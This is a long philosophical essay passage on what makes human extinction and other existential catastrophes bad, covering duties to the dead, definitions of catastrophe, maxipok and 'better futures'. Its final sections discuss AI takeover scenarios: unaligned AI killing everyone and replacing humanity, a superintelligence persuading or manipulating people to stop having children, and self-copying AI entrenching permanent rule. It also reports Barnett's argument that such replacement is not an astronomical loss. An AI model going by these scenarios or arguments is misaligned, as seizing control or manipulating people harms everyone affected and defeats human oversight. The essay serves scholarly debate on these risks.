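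Drawing on Adams, Bostrom suggested in his 2013 paper that we may also have a custodial duty to preserve what our ancestors handed down and pass it safely to our descendants. He thought we should not abandon the story of civilisation while it is so far from a natural end. But a curator can have a duty to look after paintings for future visitors without a duty to ensure that there are any visitors. The custodial duty gives us a reason to continue humanity only if we owe that to the people who handed the inheritance down, or if the inheritance is worth continuing for its own sake.

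In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the second possibility from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but he felt that humanity was in the middle of something exciting and that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon".

Knutzen distinguishes projects that can make progress towards a goal from those that can only continue. His example of the first kind is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art has no comparable end point. Scheffler's view and the total view concern values that could in principle continue forever, whereas finishing a project is valuable only once. This value also depends on history, because humanity would not have this reason to continue if it had never started such projects.

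He thinks justice cannot be the reason for keeping humanity going, though finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason. We ought to make sure that everyone has enough to eat, but if there were no people, no one would be hungry. Adams, by contrast, included the aspiration for a just society in the human project. If a just world community would be a great achievement, as Parfit's idealists believe, and more than an absence of wrongs, its loss seems to belong on the list too.

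Knutzen argues that finishing science would have value beyond the well-being it would produce. Suppose one possible future has a huge population that makes little scientific progress, and another has a smaller population that makes much more. If average well-being is the same in both, the first has more total well-being, but we might still find the second more meaningful and have some reason to choose it.

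He takes seriously the worry that this is like asking people to pass a light from hand to hand to make a pattern visible only from space, with nobody there to see it. He answers that science differs because people care about it and the understanding it produces is worth having. This answer is persuasive as long as there are scientists to have that understanding. But it is less clear that completing physics a year before the last physicist died would be much better than almost completing it.

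Scientists in earlier centuries would also share in the achievement. Knutzen compares them to runners in a relay race so long that most of the team will be dead by the finish. If a later runner wins, the whole team has won. Extinction would deprive the earlier scientists of that victory. But Knutzen warns that it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about one's own contribution, and a person who never took part could still want humanity to finish.

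### Debts to the dead

The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons after the Second World War, thought that extinction would bring a "second death" to the dead. Their lives now have a place in the memories and histories of the living, but after extinction nobody would be left to remember them. Scheffler similarly observes that many people seem to feel that being gone really consists in being forgotten. He doesn't think this is irrational, provided that they make no factual mistake about death. But nearly everyone who died before 1800 has already been forgotten as an individual. Extinction would also end the collective memory in which even forgotten people have some part.

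A more demanding argument appeals to what the dead gave up. In a 2020 paper, Kaczmarek and Beard proposed the "Unfinished Business Account", which differs from Knutzen's view despite the name. Their later reply, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, restates it. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, and reasonably judges that it will allow another person to achieve a greater good. On this account, if the beneficiary fails to promote that good, he wrongs the person who made the sacrifice.

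In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, a stranger called Michael gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we would likewise wrong people who made sacrifices for us if we let humanity end, because those sacrifices would achieve less than they could have. This argument lets equivalence theorists point to people who actually existed and would have a complaint.

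In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objected that it was unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument relied on an unsupported assumption that people can benefit from being brought into existence.

According to Kaczmarek and Beard, she considered several places to draw a line between worthwhile sacrifices and those that are not. She also denied that wasting a gift betrays anyone's trust when there was no prior agreement. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they renovate their kitchen instead, they have not betrayed me.

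Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need to draw a line. They think the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, but may be justified because saving the money would have meant giving up something they badly wanted. This largely answers the objection, but it also makes the duty much weaker. Almost any sacrifice could achieve a little more, so if each missed benefit is a wrong, we constantly commit small wrongs for which we have adequate excuses. Most people would conclude that they owe the million-dollar donor little more than thanks.

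On the second objection, Kaczmarek and Beard admit that they again rely on Parfit's idea that existence can be good for a person, but they say that few moral theories rule this out. On their view, the complaint comes from the dead, not from future people who miss out on the benefit. They also point to our gratitude towards Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officers who helped prevent nuclear war during false alarms. Many people alive today would never have been born if the war had happened, so Petrov and Arkhipov did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet it still seems appropriate for these people to be grateful.

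This shows that Kaczmarek and Beard don't assume outright what they set out to prove. But Finneron-Burns can still ask why a dead person's sacrifice should be less worthwhile because happy people are never born, if their missing happiness is otherwise no loss. The answer may depend on what the dead were hoping for. Someone who risked her life specifically so that humanity would have a long future might have a complaint if we casually ended it, even if we were neutral about creating happy people.

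The liver case also differs from peaceful extinction because Jeff throws away his own life, while a generation that chose to have no children could use everything it had inherited to live long and happy lives. A closer parallel would be a Jeff who recovers, lives to 90 and decides not to become a donor himself. He may be less generous than Michael, but he hasn't wasted Michael's gift. So after Finneron-Burns's reply, Kaczmarek and Beard still have a reason against squandering what earlier generations left, but a much weaker one against a voluntary and comfortable extinction.

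### Children, time and a well-planned ending

None of these views implies that we should have as many children as possible. Like Frick's view, they would affect a couple's choice about having children only if the population were about to fall too low to recover. Kaczmarek and Beard say that nobody can oblige us to sacrifice more than they did themselves. That limit alone may not protect people who don't want children, since some of our benefactors gave their lives. But Kaczmarek and Beard also say that our obligations to the past should broadly fit our long-term interests and our own idea of a good life, and this condition does protect them.

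The duty also applies to fewer past people than it may seem. Conscripts and slaves did not choose their sacrifices, and most parents in the Middle Ages were thinking of their own children, not of humanity in the 21st century. Over the centuries, a sacrifice may achieve most of what the person who made it hoped for, which weakens their claim. But each generation makes new sacrifices and starts new projects, so the reasons as a whole need not weaken. Scheffler's reason also persists, because every generation wants someone to come after it.

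Suppose everyone freely agreed to have no more children, and the last generations spent a century preparing, finishing what science they could and writing down the stories of people who would otherwise be forgotten. Knutzen's reason for regret would disappear if the important projects were complete. Bostrom's talk of a natural end suggests that his custodial duty might also allow such an ending. Scheffler's reason for regret would remain, because people who love music or their country usually want it to continue, and neither is a project that can be finished. Anders's second death would still come once nobody could read the records.

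Even if everyone alive agreed to have no successors, that would not settle everything, because the dead cannot agree. The argument from past sacrifices is therefore one of the few ways to object to a peaceful, voluntary extinction on someone's behalf without appealing to people who are never born.

These losses fall on people who exist or have existed but depend on what happens afterwards, so they do not fit a simple choice between deaths now and lives later. If person-affecting theorists accept that people can lose something without ever experiencing the loss, they could think that being extinct is bad, and hold a further-loss view, without wanting there to be more happy people.

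It is harder to show that the losses are large enough to outweigh 98% of the deaths, as Parfit's ranking requires. If only the living lost anything, the lack of successors would have to be nearly as bad for each of them as an early death. If all 100 billion or so people since the Toba eruption lost something, an average loss about 8% as bad as an early death would be enough. But it is hard to believe that a hunter who died 50,000 years ago loses that much. If only the living lost 8% each, their losses would add the equivalent of 640 million deaths. That is eight times the deaths among the last 1% of people in Parfit's war, but less than a tenth of the deaths among the first 99%.

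## Which catastrophes count if humanity survives?

Suppose a dictator takes over the whole world and uses surveillance and obedient machines to make the regime permanent. Nobody dies early, people go on having children, and humanity lasts as long as it would have otherwise, but every life is only half as good. If Bostrom's Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is right, then on the total view this is as bad as losing 5 × 10¹⁵ of them, which is 625,000 times the number of people now alive.

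An equivalence theorist can condemn the dictator too, because people suffer under the regime. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions another possibility, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without making humanity die out sooner. If the population shrank gradually because people had fewer children, and life stayed as good as before, an equivalence theorist would have no objection. On the total view, this could be nearly as bad as extinction.

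### Bostrom's four classes

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest it could ever achieve.

1. Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity. For example, an engineered virus kills everyone this century.
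2. Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. After a nuclear war, the survivors live by subsistence farming, and their descendants never rebuild an advanced civilisation.
3. Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is irredeemably flawed. A world dictatorship masters every useful technology and uses it to stay in power forever, while most people live badly.
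4. Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. A free and happy civilisation hands control of its defences to one ruler, who turns out to be cruel and whom nobody can remove.

None of these catastrophes has to involve early deaths. Even extinction could happen without them, if people stopped having children. A dictatorship can belong to more than one class, since a regime that banned scientific research would also be a case of stagnation.

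Observers could identify extinction by looking for survivors and, in principle, stagnation by measuring technology, but to identify the other two classes they would have to decide what is valuable. Suppose everyone in a mature civilisation spends their life in a blissful simulation, and nobody raises children or makes anything. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, might say that humanity had fulfilled its potential. Someone who thinks a good life needs love, purpose or justice might call it a flawed realisation. They could disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened even if they agreed on every fact about how these people live.

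A civilisation of unconscious machines, or one that combined great happiness with great suffering, would raise the same difficulty. To call an outcome subsequent ruination, we have to judge both that a civilisation's prospects were good and that what replaced them is not.

### Greaves's definitions

Greaves wants a definition that covers all these kinds of catastrophe. The simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, is too broad. Under the laws of physics, humanity will end eventually, and it would be no catastrophe to die out after lasting as long as physically possible. It would not necessarily be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species, either. "Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" avoids both problems, but it excludes the dictatorship and the subsistence farmers, because intelligent life survives in both cases.

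She then considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A large fraction might be 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The problem with this definition is that it can count a trivial action as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help someone across the road. The delay changes whom they meet and which children are later born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children becomes a permanent world dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange, but possibly correct, to call your help an existential catastrophe. Calling it one would not give you a reason to refuse to help, since refusing might just as easily have led to a dictator.

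Counting only the harm within an event itself, as we count the drownings in a tsunami, would exclude the road-crossing. But it would also exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the value lost in a premature extinction lies in the centuries that would have followed. Greaves observes that when people call extinction an existential catastrophe, they are thinking primarily of its effects on the whole future. This observation is about how people use the concept, and it does not show that equivalence theorists are wrong about what makes extinction bad.

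Her next candidate replaces actual value with expected value, using probabilities based on the evidence. Helping someone across the road no longer counts, because nothing in the evidence suggests that it will make the future worse. To see what is still wrong, suppose a dictatorship has already taken over and has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. The public thinks there is only a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. Let a permanent dictatorship be worth 5 and a successful revolution 100, with extinction at zero. The expected value of the future is

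0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5.

Then someone discovers proof that the regime is permanent, and the expected value falls to 5. This 94% drop makes the discovery seem to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to call it only evidence of one, since the real damage happened when the dictator took over.

She solves this by asking how likely a permanent dictatorship would be if people found proof of it, rather than how likely it is given that they do find proof. Finding proof would not make the regime permanent, so the chance stays at 10% and the expected value at 90.5. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging, and some use it in decision theory to separate what an action causes from what it is only evidence for.

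Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing can destroy it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing. On the same scale as before, a free future worth 100 remains possible, so humanity's potential is intact. But if that free future was previously certain, the expected value has fallen from 100 to 5.95, which seems bad enough to be a catastrophe.

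Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. This definition leaves out dictatorships, because the reason to fear them is that people will not act well. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, in which case the two approaches are equivalent.

The definition she prefers also requires the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, it would cover a case in which a sadist created an enormous number of people this century and tortured them all for life, but left no lasting damage. In her final version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys much of humanity's expected value. She calculates expected value with probabilities that depend on the evidence, and uses counterfactual imaging to determine how an event changes them. The evidence has to come from before the event. Otherwise, if a permanent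 dictatorship had taken over in 2010 and everyone knew it, today's probabilities would already include the loss.

This definition uses extinction as its standard of comparison, so it picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. An equivalence theorist who sees nothing wrong with a peaceful extinction but is horrified by a permanent dictatorship would need a different standard. Greaves leaves open what that standard should be.

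### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that the study of existential risk builds contested values into its definition of risk. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. They call the field's dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to a combination of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that posthuman ways of living are worth exploring.

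Their objection is clearest in the case of stagnation. Suppose people live on Earth for another billion years, sustainably and as equals, without much more technology than they have now. Bostrom's scheme puts this future in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that hard to accept. The classification makes more sense if 10¹⁶ lives on Earth are compared with Bostrom's 10⁵² simulated lives, since they would be a tiny fraction of that number. Someone who sees no need to fill the universe with simulated minds has no reason to make that comparison.

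Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people hold the values behind this view. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry about relying on it to decide which dangers to study and what governments should do about them, since those decisions affect people who do not share it. They would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good.

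Greaves's work suggests the best answer to this criticism. The only purely descriptive definition she finds is premature extinction, which leaves out permanent dictatorship. Anyone who wants to include such cases must make a value judgement, but that judgement need not be built into the definition. Her own definition doesn't mention technology, so someone who thinks a billion quiet years on Earth would be an excellent future can use it without calling that future a catastrophe. Bostrom's classes are more open to the criticism because they refer to technological maturity. Greaves points out that people who replace evaluative words with descriptive ones rely on their own beliefs about what is valuable, which others may not share.

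She also suggests letting the concept stay evaluative but analysing particular events in less value-laden terms. Engineers and political scientists could study how a regime might use AI to make itself permanent without first agreeing how bad that would be. This is close to the separation Cremer and Kemp want.

Greaves's argument does not answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who makes the judgements. Someone still has to apply an open definition, and if a small group with similar values does so for everyone else, the results may be much the same as before. Cremer and Kemp recommend a more diverse field and democratic deliberation over its policy proposals, and Greaves's argument gives no reason to reject either.

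### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. The rule ignores differences among OK outcomes and among outcomes that are not OK, so it is especially important where the line between the two groups is drawn.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which this leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. Governments can eliminate the risk by forming a strong world government, but that government would be somewhat authoritarian and would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%.

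The paper separates the effect of a choice into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do. If a choice changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the expected value changes by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first part comes from the change in existential risk and the second from the change in the quality of the future. With *K*₀ set at 1, the world government gains 0.01 from lower risk and loses 0.05 from lower quality, so it makes the future worse by 0.04 overall. But a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe, so following maxipok means choosing the world government.

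Such cases would be less of a problem for Bostrom if nearly all likely futures were either very good or very bad, since there would then be little to gain from improving a future that was already OK. He says the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply futures divide in this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and examines three reasons for believing it.

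Any reasonably good civilisation may gradually discover what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator might discover what is best and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

Another possibility is that value has a ceiling. Hardly anyone would trade a future in which 100 billion people live free, peaceful and very happy lives on a restored Earth for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that future is close to the ceiling, many other futures in which humanity survives might be too. But suffering does not seem to have a corresponding limit, so futures could still vary greatly in how bad they were. A ceiling would also make the value of what we do today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens had fared, which seems irrelevant.

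The third reason is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every future that failed to find it nearly worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on this, but points out that different groups might settle different parts of space. If those who used their resources in the best way controlled 30% of the stars, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better.

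A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought dividing up space might have the opposite effect. With a vast number of independent groups, their differences would average out and the total would be hard for anyone to change, so the most important thing would be to survive until the division. Which effect is more plausible depends on the number of groups, which nobody knows.

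### Survival multiplied by quality

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, makes a broader case against concentrating on survival. A supplement to the series, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), approximates the expected value of the future as

*S* × *F*,

where *S* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *F* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, as a fraction of the best future we could feasibly achieve.

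In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill illustrates this with an *S* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

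The two losses account for only 0.74 of the 0.92 shortfall. The other 0.18 can be gained only by solving both problems, because survival is worth more when the future is better. If we had already made the future as good as possible, guaranteeing survival would be worth 0.2 instead of 0.02.

| Chance of survival | Quality if we survive | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting quality |
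|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's figures, and the last shows how much the result depends on them. Perfecting quality is worth more than guaranteeing survival exactly when *S* is greater than *F*. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if surviving futures fall far short of the best.

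That assumption is stronger than it may appear. In this model, a future 10% as good as the best is no better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill thinks that even a world most of us would call a utopia might achieve only a small part of what is possible. But people who would refuse to gamble away the happy world of 100 billion must either think it is quite close to the best or reject expected value as a guide to such gambles. If they think it is quite close to the best and expect survivors to build something like it, they should care more about survival.

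MacAskill gives two further reasons for working on the quality of the future. A civilisation that only just escapes extinction is more likely to be badly organised and vulnerable, so the futures we save may be worse than average. And most people already have selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes, but few have such reasons to improve the distant future.

### Can we improve the distant future?

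MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is that improving the future may be much harder than protecting it. He claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority. On his illustrative figures, removing 1% of the risk to survival would do as much good as closing about 0.03% of the gap in quality. So the same effort could solve a 36 times smaller share of the quality problem than of the survival problem and still be equally valuable.

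That margin matters little if we have no idea what would help. Maxime Riche quotes an argument that the long-term future is too complex, and the evidence too thin, for us to find reliable ways of improving it, whereas biosecurity and AI safety offer clearer ways to make a difference. MacAskill's suggestions include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values, and deciding carefully who owns space and what rights digital beings have. Some of these resemble existing work on existential risk, which makes them less speculative but also makes the two approaches less distinct.

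Another worry is that improvements will not last. Empires and moral codes have come and gone, while extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that some arrangements could become equally permanent, perhaps within this century. An advanced AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check that its goals never changed. Groups that settled other star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely because of the distances involved. According to the paper, a permanent arrangement of some kind is at least as likely to be established this century as extinction is to occur.

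Even a brief dictatorship could then have lasting effects. A dictator who expected to rule for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and acquire the necessary AI during those twenty.

If these arguments failed and only extinction had permanent effects, that would support maximising the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. Under that rule, permanent dictatorships would no longer count.

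Showing that we could have a permanent effect is easier than showing that it would be a good one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a mostly sympathetic review, finds that MacAskill gives no evidence that the effect would be good. A space treaty signed now might prevent wiser people from writing a better one later. Making people immortal would certainly shape the future, but immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes or learn from them. The review also criticizes one of the essays for modeling a future's quality as a product of positive factors, which leaves out futures worse than nothing.

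This objection applies to some of MacAskill's proposals more than others. We can be more confident that it would be bad for one person to control the world forever than that any particular treaty would be good. The evidence therefore favours preventing irreversible mistakes over trying to design an ideal society. Several of the paper's suggestions are cautious in this way, such as clauses that require countries to renew major treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

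### Agreeing on what to aim for

People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that they do not want to die. The United States, China and Russia might promise not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, should become permanent. Easier agreement is a practical advantage of maxipok, even if maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer.

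MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia rather than choosing an ideal future now. Viatopia is a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, major decisions follow careful reflection, and society can find its own way to something close to the best. That reduces the disagreement, but a government that rejects moral pluralism would reject viatopia too. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* concludes, more worryingly, that if we do not expect future people to converge on the correct moral view, the model seems to give each of us a reason to make sure that our own view wins.

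Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, thinks the paper attacks a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which one counterexample does not refute. To replace it, we would need another rule that usually gave better advice. Cotton-Barratt also defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most permanent arrangements that moved us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those arrangements would themselves be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

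Whether he is right depends partly on the definition. Suppose humanity drifts into a permanent future 10% as good as the best, as MacAskill expects. If we measure the loss against the best future that was once possible, humanity has lost 90% of the value. On Greaves's definition, it has lost nothing, because the expected value was 10% all along.

Similar confusion arose during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025. Participants discussed whether additional effort would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. One participant explained that "extinction" here referred to all Earth-originating civilisation. If AI killed every human and built a lasting civilisation of its own, that would not count as extinction, so a person whose main aim was to stop AI from killing everyone would have to vote for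 improving the future.

Another participant doubted that the question was worth debating in public, because few actions predictably do one of these things and not the other. That is true of much work on AI and pandemics, but less true of a choice like the strong world government, which makes humanity safe from extinction but leaves society permanently less free.

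## Would artificial successors preserve what matters?

Under the rules of that debate, every human could die without it counting as extinction. Several philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to allow the same thing. Bostrom uses it to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, because he doubts that the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth valuing. He thought it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us.

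Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Ord includes any new moral agents that we create. An unconscious system that designs starships is intelligent, but on most views it has no moral status. A blissfully happy machine that never wonders what it ought to do might have the moral status of a person without being a moral agent, in which case it would fit the first definition but not the second.

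Suppose human extinction means that members of humanity once existed and none exist now. Torres argues that, on Bostrom's definition of humanity, a superintelligence that killed everyone and took over the Earth would not have caused human extinction, because it would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. The same would be true on Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the superintelligence had at least our moral status and counted as our descendant. Torres says such an event would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

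None of these authors has to think this outcome acceptable. In Bostrom's scheme, a world of pointless machines could still be a flawed realisation.

Two people who agree that we must prevent human extinction may want to preserve different things. One wants *Homo sapiens* to survive, while the other would be content for posthumans to take our place and may be working to create them, which the first would find repugnant. Torres suggests that some forms of transhumanism and longtermism might therefore count as pro-extinctionist. The label seems fair for someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to disappear, but less so for someone who merely thinks good successors would make up for much of the loss.

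### Three cases

Three ways in which machines or posthumans might succeed us help to separate the views:

1. Machines kill everyone and carry on without us, but they are not conscious.
2. Machines kill everyone and carry on without us, and they are conscious and flourish.
3. Over many generations, people willingly change their bodies and minds until their descendants are no longer human in the biological sense. Nobody dies early.

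| View | Unconscious machines | Flourishing conscious machines | Gradual, willing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Almost all future value disappears | Could be as good as human survival, or better | As good as the successors' lives |
| Humanity's final value | Lost | Lost, unless machines can be part of humanity | Survives if enough of what made humanity valuable carries over |
| Duties to the past | Mostly unmet | Partly met if the machines continue inherited projects | Mostly met |
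| Equivalence view | Terrible, because of the deaths | Equally terrible, for the same reason | Not bad if nobody suffers |

On the total view, it doesn't matter in principle who has the good lives. According to Greaves, two traits make humans special among the species now on Earth: an unusually high capacity for well-being, and the intelligence that has let us raise our numbers and living standards and might let us settle space. She thinks our replacement by beings with both traits need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even if unconscious machines replaced us, the future could still be good if they created large numbers of other beings who lived very well.

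The second case is awkward for the total view. If the human future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, a machine civilisation that was better by one part in a million would add the equivalent of ten billion lives, more than enough to outweigh killing everyone now alive. The total view only ranks outcomes, so it doesn't imply that anyone may do the killing. But many people will find it hard to believe that such a small improvement could make this the better outcome.

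People who think humanity has final value have to decide what they value about it. Frick lists language, reason, art and science among humanity's special capacities, and conscious machines might have them all. Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, so on her view humanity would end in the second case however well the machines lived. Cohen would also see a reason to refuse the exchange. The third case is harder for both of them, because there may be no generation at which humanity clearly ends.

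The dead would lose different things depending on what they worked for. A cure for cancer is no use to machines, but machines could finish the physics that people began. They could also remember us, which would spare the dead the "second death" that Anders feared. A woman who risked her life so that her grandchildren could live in freedom has a stronger complaint if machines kill them, however well the machines remember her.

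For an equivalence theorist, the first two cases are equally bad so long as the machines in the second do not suffer. The third case is unobjectionable only if people change willingly. Torres imagines an extremely persuasive superintelligence that convinces everyone to stop having children. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if it relied on good arguments and nobody acted under pressure, but they could object if it manipulated people.

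On the total view, people's willingness to change doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because they can be mistaken about what they are turning into. They might gradually replace their brains with devices that behave the same way but feel nothing. Each generation could agree to the next step without anyone reporting that anything was missing, and the third case would then end with the same empty future as the first.

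### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano was early to ask when an unaligned AI, by which he meant one that does not try to do what its operators want, would be morally valuable. He disagreed with the many people who told him that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do, and with the people working on AI safety who often told him that no unaligned AI could be a good successor.

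Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, the successor's future has to be more than 90% as good as the future with an aligned AI.

He warns against confusing the question of whether an AI can suffer with the question of whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. If an AI can suffer, we should not mistreat it, but he thinks the second question matters far more for the long-run future. For example, a conscious machine might want only to cover every planet with identical obelisks. It would be wrong to torture this machine, but that is no reason to let it carry out its plan.

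Optimists often think of AI systems as children who will grow up and make their own strange kind of art. Christiano thinks it is just as realistic to compare them to corporations, like an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit, though he finds neither comparison accurate. He also worries that companies will build machines that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy, so that anyone who questions their moral worth looks like a monster.

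Christiano's main example of a good unaligned successor is deliberately far-fetched. Suppose we simulated the evolution of life on a planet until a civilisation appeared, and then gave that civilisation control of our world. Nobody would have designed its members to do what we want. But if they came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, it is hard to see why their flourishing should matter much less than ours. He also appeals to the golden rule, since we might hope that another civilisation in our position would do the same for us.

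He would first test whether the simulated civilisation was kind, which weakens the example. A civilisation that passed would share some of our most important values, even though nobody had aligned it. The example therefore shows that a good successor need not take orders from us, but not that a successor with thoroughly alien aims would be good.

Christiano was very unsure how much an unaligned AI's own flourishing would be worth. Forced to guess, he said it might recover 25% of the expected value we would lose by building such an AI, but that with more thought his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%. If an unaligned AI would otherwise destroy all the value of a future with 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's figure, recovering 25% would still leave a loss equivalent to 7.5 × 10¹⁵ lives. Christiano strongly preferred to build aligned AI in any case, because people who keep control can hand it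 over later.

### Barnett's catastrophe of replacement

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, is more optimistic about unaligned AI. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that many people expect little of value from it because they picture a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He bases this partly on a poll he ran on Twitter.

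A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thought the more important question was what humans and unaligned AIs would choose to spend their resources on. The commenter did not expect most future beings to exist because of economic production, and thought that people who reflected a lot would become more altruistic, but admitted that none of these considerations made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

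In 2025 Barnett argued that the usual case for delaying AI is less utilitarian than it looks. That case takes Bostrom's reasoning about small reductions in risk, applies it to AI, and concludes that a long delay is worthwhile. The reasoning makes sense for an asteroid that leaves nobody to settle the stars, but AI systems that killed us could settle the stars themselves. Barnett concluded that people who regard the two disasters as equally bad are probably attached to the human species as such. He called this speciesist, meaning that it favours a group merely because of its species.

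In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) calls an AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not a loss on the scale of the 10²³ future lives in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. He would therefore weigh the risk of a takeover against the benefits AI could bring to people alive today.

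Barnett had earlier compared replacement by AI to the replacement of one human generation by the next. He argued that everyone now alive will die anyway, and other people with somewhat different values will take over. Critics replied that we share genes and a culture with the next generation, so its values will probably be much closer to ours than an AI's would be. One added that we have inherited obligations to the next generation and have no right to trade away its influence. Barnett answered that developers will train future AIs on human data, so their values will not be arbitrary. That is true, but a system can learn a great deal about what people value without coming to share those values.

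Some people who fear AI care about more than their own species. Nate Soares expects AI to destroy everything we value, but he says he would count a future full of strange artificial minds having their own sort of fun as a win. He thinks the machines would instead leave the universe bleak and desolate. His disagreement with Barnett is about what the machines would be like, and a utilitarian could take either side.

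Barnett replies that we know too little about the aims of future AIs to assume that they would create less value than humans, so uncertainty favours neither delay nor speed. But David Denkenberger, commenting on Barnett's essay, pointed out that the long-run difference would be negligible only if the human and AI futures were almost exactly equal in value. With 10²³ lives at stake, a difference of one part in ten trillion would equal ten billion lives.

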